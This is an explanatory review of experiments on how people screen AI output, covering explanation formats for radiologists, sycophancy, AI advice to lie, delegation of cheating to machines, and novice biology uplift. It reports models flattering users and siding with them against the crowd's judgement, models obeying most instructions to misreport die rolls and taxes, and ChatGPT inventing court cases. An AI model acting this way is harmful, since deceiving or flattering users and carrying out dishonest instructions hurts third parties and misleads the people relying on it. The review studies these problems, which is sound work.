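An explanation can expose a mistake or make it more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanation formats on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications.

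The table shows how often radiologists gave a different diagnosis from the AI's. For the ranked list, it counts only the AI's top choice. The ranges come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

| What the radiologists saw | Share of AI diagnoses that were right | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
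| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 70% | 6–9% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 20–37% | 12–25% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation. They rejected 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and fewer than 10% of its right ones, a gap of at least 60 points. The gaps in the experiments with ordinary users were far smaller.

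Step-by-step explanations don't seem to have helped radiologists catch more errors. Radiologists who saw little or no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses at least as often. LMU Klinikum's report that step-by-step explanations help radiologists recognize errors is true only in comparison with the ranked list. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the main benefit was that radiologists accepted more of the right answers. The AI was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

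The formats are hard to compare because the AI's answers differed between them. The AI was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with little or no explanation, and these weren't all the same cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The step-by-step answers were also about three times as long as the bare diagnoses, so they took longer to read.

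Radiologists who saw the AI's ranked list of five diagnoses rejected few of its wrong first choices, even though doctors often list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

Showing people arguments for both sides helped somewhat more. In their experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before the conversation began. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was also a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

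### Uncertainty, sources and warnings

It can help if a chatbot says when it isn't sure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressing doubt helps only if the AI does it for the answers that are likely to be wrong. An AI that confidently invents a court case doesn't warn the reader, and if an AI always expressed doubt, people would learn to ignore the warnings.

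Links to sources make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A source helps only if it is independent of the AI, so the copies of court opinions that ChatGPT wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* were worthless as evidence that the cases existed.

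General warnings don't tell people which answers to doubt. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three measures with 400 people, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain parts of the answer. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers also knew that some would be wrong, but they still did no better than if they had copied the answers.

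Telling people what to check can also fail to help. Recchia and colleagues gave half of the freelancers a list of AI-written questions to research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. That half got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the rest. Among the first 67 participants to finish, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse.

Incentives have had mixed results. People working on Shaw and Nave's puzzles caught bad output twice as often when they received payment and immediate feedback, but a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5. Participants could earn that bonus only if another AI became more accurate by imitating how they had questioned the chatbot. Nobody earned it, and a simpler reward for correct answers might have worked better.

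### Software that checks citations

Another AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and had GPT-5 look for mistakes with access to a legal database. It found 82.8% of the mistakes but scored only 60.5% on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, which implies that about half of its alerts were wrong. It was good at spotting cases that didn't exist but found only 18.2% of incorrect page references.

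About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are presumably much rarer in most real briefs, so an even larger share of alerts would be false, and someone would still have to check each one.

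## Do readers screen harm to other people as well as to themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, the planted errors would hurt the reader, but a lot of AI output mainly affects somebody else. The studies of clinicians and programmers come closest to covering this, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient and insecure code puts the program's users at risk. But clinicians have a professional duty to their patients that most readers don't have to the people their decisions affect.

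Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a notice telling a tenant to move out, and the draft gives the tenant less time than the law requires. A careless landlord sends it without checking the date, because the tenant is the one who has to move. A self-interested landlord suspects the date is wrong but sends the notice anyway because an early departure is convenient. A malicious landlord asked for a letter that would frighten the tenant into leaving, so the draft suits him.

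A landlord's judgment can fail to protect a tenant from a harmful letter in three ways. A careless landlord doesn't notice the harm. A self-interested landlord recognizes it but sends the letter anyway. A malicious landlord sends the letter to cause that harm, so recognizing it gives them no reason to stop.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview". That is a good reason to let people risk their own savings, but not to let a landlord risk a tenant's home.

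Nobody seems to have measured directly whether people catch fewer errors when the errors would harm someone else. A simple test would be to repeat the Bayreuth study of index funds with half of the investors choosing for a stranger, then compare how often each group catches errors. The existing evidence comes from experiments on apologies, die rolls and taxes, which measure whether people hold back from harming or cheating others but not how often they catch errors.

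### Hearing only one side

Careless readers don't want to hurt anyone, so they might not act on harmful advice if something reminded them of the person it would affect. A chatbot could remind them, but many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter their users too much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer of every post in the sample, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

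The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways.

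People who received sycophantic replies were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. Whether people thought a reply came from an AI or a person made no clear difference.

The comparison group in each experiment also read AI replies, but less flattering ones. Without a group that got no advice, the results don't show how much the sycophantic replies discouraged people from apologizing and how much the other replies encouraged them. But people were influenced by whichever reply they got, and they didn't seem to recognize the sycophantic ones as worse. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9%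 higher. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

The earlier version suggests one reason why people became less willing to apologize. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Readers can easily overlook a missing point of view.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants for fairly minor conflicts in which it wasn't obvious who was at fault, so some of them may have been right not to apologize.

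### Advice to lie

Readers can see that a recommended action is wrong and still gain from taking it. Some companies use software that analyzes recordings of sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) points out that such software could learn that deceiving customers increases sales, and recommend doing so.

To test whether people would follow such advice, the researchers had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. They paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants £0.50 for reporting a one, £1 for a two and so on up to £3 for a six. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the texts came from people and some from GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on the human-written advice. A control group received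 no advice.

Nobody could check an individual's roll, but honest reports would average 3.5. If everyone claimed a six, the average would be 6, so the last column of the table shows how far each group's average moved from 3.5 toward 6. The advice groups in the table didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their text.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six | Share of the possible gain from lying |
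|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% | 20% |
| AI, for honesty | 4.01 | 21.9% | 20% |
| Human, for honesty | 3.93 | 19.3% | 17% |
| AI, for dishonesty | 4.60 | 32.4% | 44% |
| Human, for dishonesty | 4.59 | 38.9% | 44% |

People who read the AI's dishonest advice claimed more than twice as much undeserved money as people who read nothing. The AI's honest advice had no measurable effect, although the control group lied enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Screening would have produced the opposite pattern. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference, and the average report was 4.62.

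The advice may have worked by making lying seem more normal. Participants didn't need it to work out how to cheat, since it was obvious that reporting a six paid best. Among participants who knew who had written their advice, those who read dishonest advice thought overreporting was more common (76 against 67 on a scale of 0 to 100) and more appropriate (34 against 26) than those who read honest advice did.

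The money came from the researchers' budget, so there was no visible victim. Participants might have been more reluctant to take money from another person. They also claimed less than half of the possible gain, even after reading advice to lie.

### When people have to cheat for themselves

When a chatbot recommends lying, the person still has to tell the lie, whereas an agent can tell it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that having to lie themselves seems to restrain people, which would support treating advice as safer than action.

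In their first study, 597 people were paid according to the reported results of ten die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The control group, who reported for themselves, were honest 95% of the time. Among those using a machine, honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll.
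- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study let people choose whether to use the machine, and the results were similar for those who did. People got the machine to lie more often when they didn't have to ask as explicitly. The results from the dial may exaggerate this pattern, because the researchers counted every setting below full accuracy as a request for at least some cheating.

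In a third study, 390 people gave written instructions, which is how people usually direct today's agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked human assistants to cheat about as often as they asked machines.

Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, as did several AI models. According to the working-paper version by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), people followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible in this die-roll task and a similar one about taxes, although refusing cost them money. The models followed about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task, but were much less likely to do so when explicitly forbidden to misreport. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and current models may refuse more often.

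Human assistants were therefore a much better check on dishonest instructions than the models were. But the assistants were carrying out someone else's scheme, while a reader has usually asked for the advice and keeps the proceeds.

In the tax task, underreporting income meant less money for a real charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, and 35% of the income they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%. Participants rated the Red Cross highly, at 5.7 out of 7, but some still chose to give it less than its full share.

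Handing a decision to a machine can make people more cooperative. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found this effect in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Selfish players in that game risk losing their own money too, so the game is a weaker test of whether people protect others.

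The die-roll experiments suggest that people are more honest when they have to act for themselves, but that advice can weaken this restraint. The 95% who reported honestly hadn't read any advice to lie. The researchers could also compare their reports with the rolls, and some participants may have suspected this. Leib and colleagues' participants also reported for themselves, but they rolled in private and could earn more from a lie. Even those who received no advice lied to some extent. Because the two studies differ in these ways, they can't show how much bad advice weakens the restraint.

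### Readers who want to do harm

A reader who wants to hurt somebody may get a correct answer from the AI. The need for a person to act on that answer then prevents harm only if the reader lacks the skill, can't be bothered, fears the consequences or has second thoughts. Being good at catching errors makes such a reader more dangerous, because they can discard the AI's mistakes and use the parts that work.

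Several studies have tested whether AI makes up for a lack of skill in biology, where some knowledge is useful for both medicine and weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks with potential for misuse. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.6.

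AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

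Wrong advice held the laboratory novices back, as did their lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reanalyzed the conversations from the eight-week trial in November 2026 and found that the models had often been wrong. If a malicious novice follows wrong advice and fails, their poor screening protects everybody else. That protection will shrink as models improve, and the reanalysis found that the 2026 models were already more accurate.

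These studies measured the skill of volunteers, not their intent, and the eight-week trial gave them a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker might have to find equipment and avoid the police, but might also be more determined and have more time.

Forecasters seem to expect some of the other obstacles to remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't separate the protection due to fear or conscience from that due to practical difficulties.

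### One malicious user in a thousand

A chatbot usually can't tell which kind of reader it has. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, for example 1,000 users, and choose the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Claude can answer other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

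Good screening by most users may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and the answer contains a mistake that would cause $100 of damage to somebody else if a well-meaning user acted on it. The 999 well-meaning users catch the mistake 90% of the time, so about 100 of them miss it and cause roughly $10,000 of damage in total. The remaining user is malicious and has a 10% chance of using the answer to cause $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000.

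The malicious user accounts for about 91% of the expected damage. If everyone else always caught the mistake, the total would fall only from about $110,000 to $100,000. Reducing the malicious user's chance of success from 10% to 5% would prevent five times as much damage. A study of this group would still report an excellent catch rate, since about 900 of the 1,000 people did no harm.

The result depends on the numbers. If only one user in 100,000 were malicious, malicious users would cause an average of $1,000 of damage per 1,000 users, and well-meaning users' mistakes would matter much more. The answers to most everyday questions also wouldn't let a malicious user do anything close to $1 million of damage.

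### What holds people back

People plausibly protect others better than these experiments suggest. Most people have a conscience, and some of the evidence comes from the same experiments. Nearly everyone in Köbis and colleagues' first study reported honestly when they had to report for themselves, and many of the human assistants gave up money to avoid cheating for someone else. In the studies with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

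Readers who harm others can also face legal penalties or damage to their reputation, as the lawyers fined over ChatGPT's invented cases did. A landlord who sends an unlawful notice may lose in court, so checking the date is in the landlord's interest too. The threat of such consequences works best when the victim can identify who did it and the offender can't open a new account, as people could at curl.

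Many people who get help with harming others probably never use it. They may have asked out of curiosity, or out of anger that later passes. In the UK trial, about a quarter of people didn't follow advice about their own problems, even though it was mostly harmless. Harmful plans often take more effort and carry more risk, so the share who drop them could be much higher. But people with a strong grudge may be unusually persistent, and no trial has tested this.

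Sometimes the person who would be harmed can check the advice instead, as opposing lawyers do when a filing cites invented cases. Similarly, a tenant who knows the legal notice period can refuse to leave early, but one who doesn't may move out.
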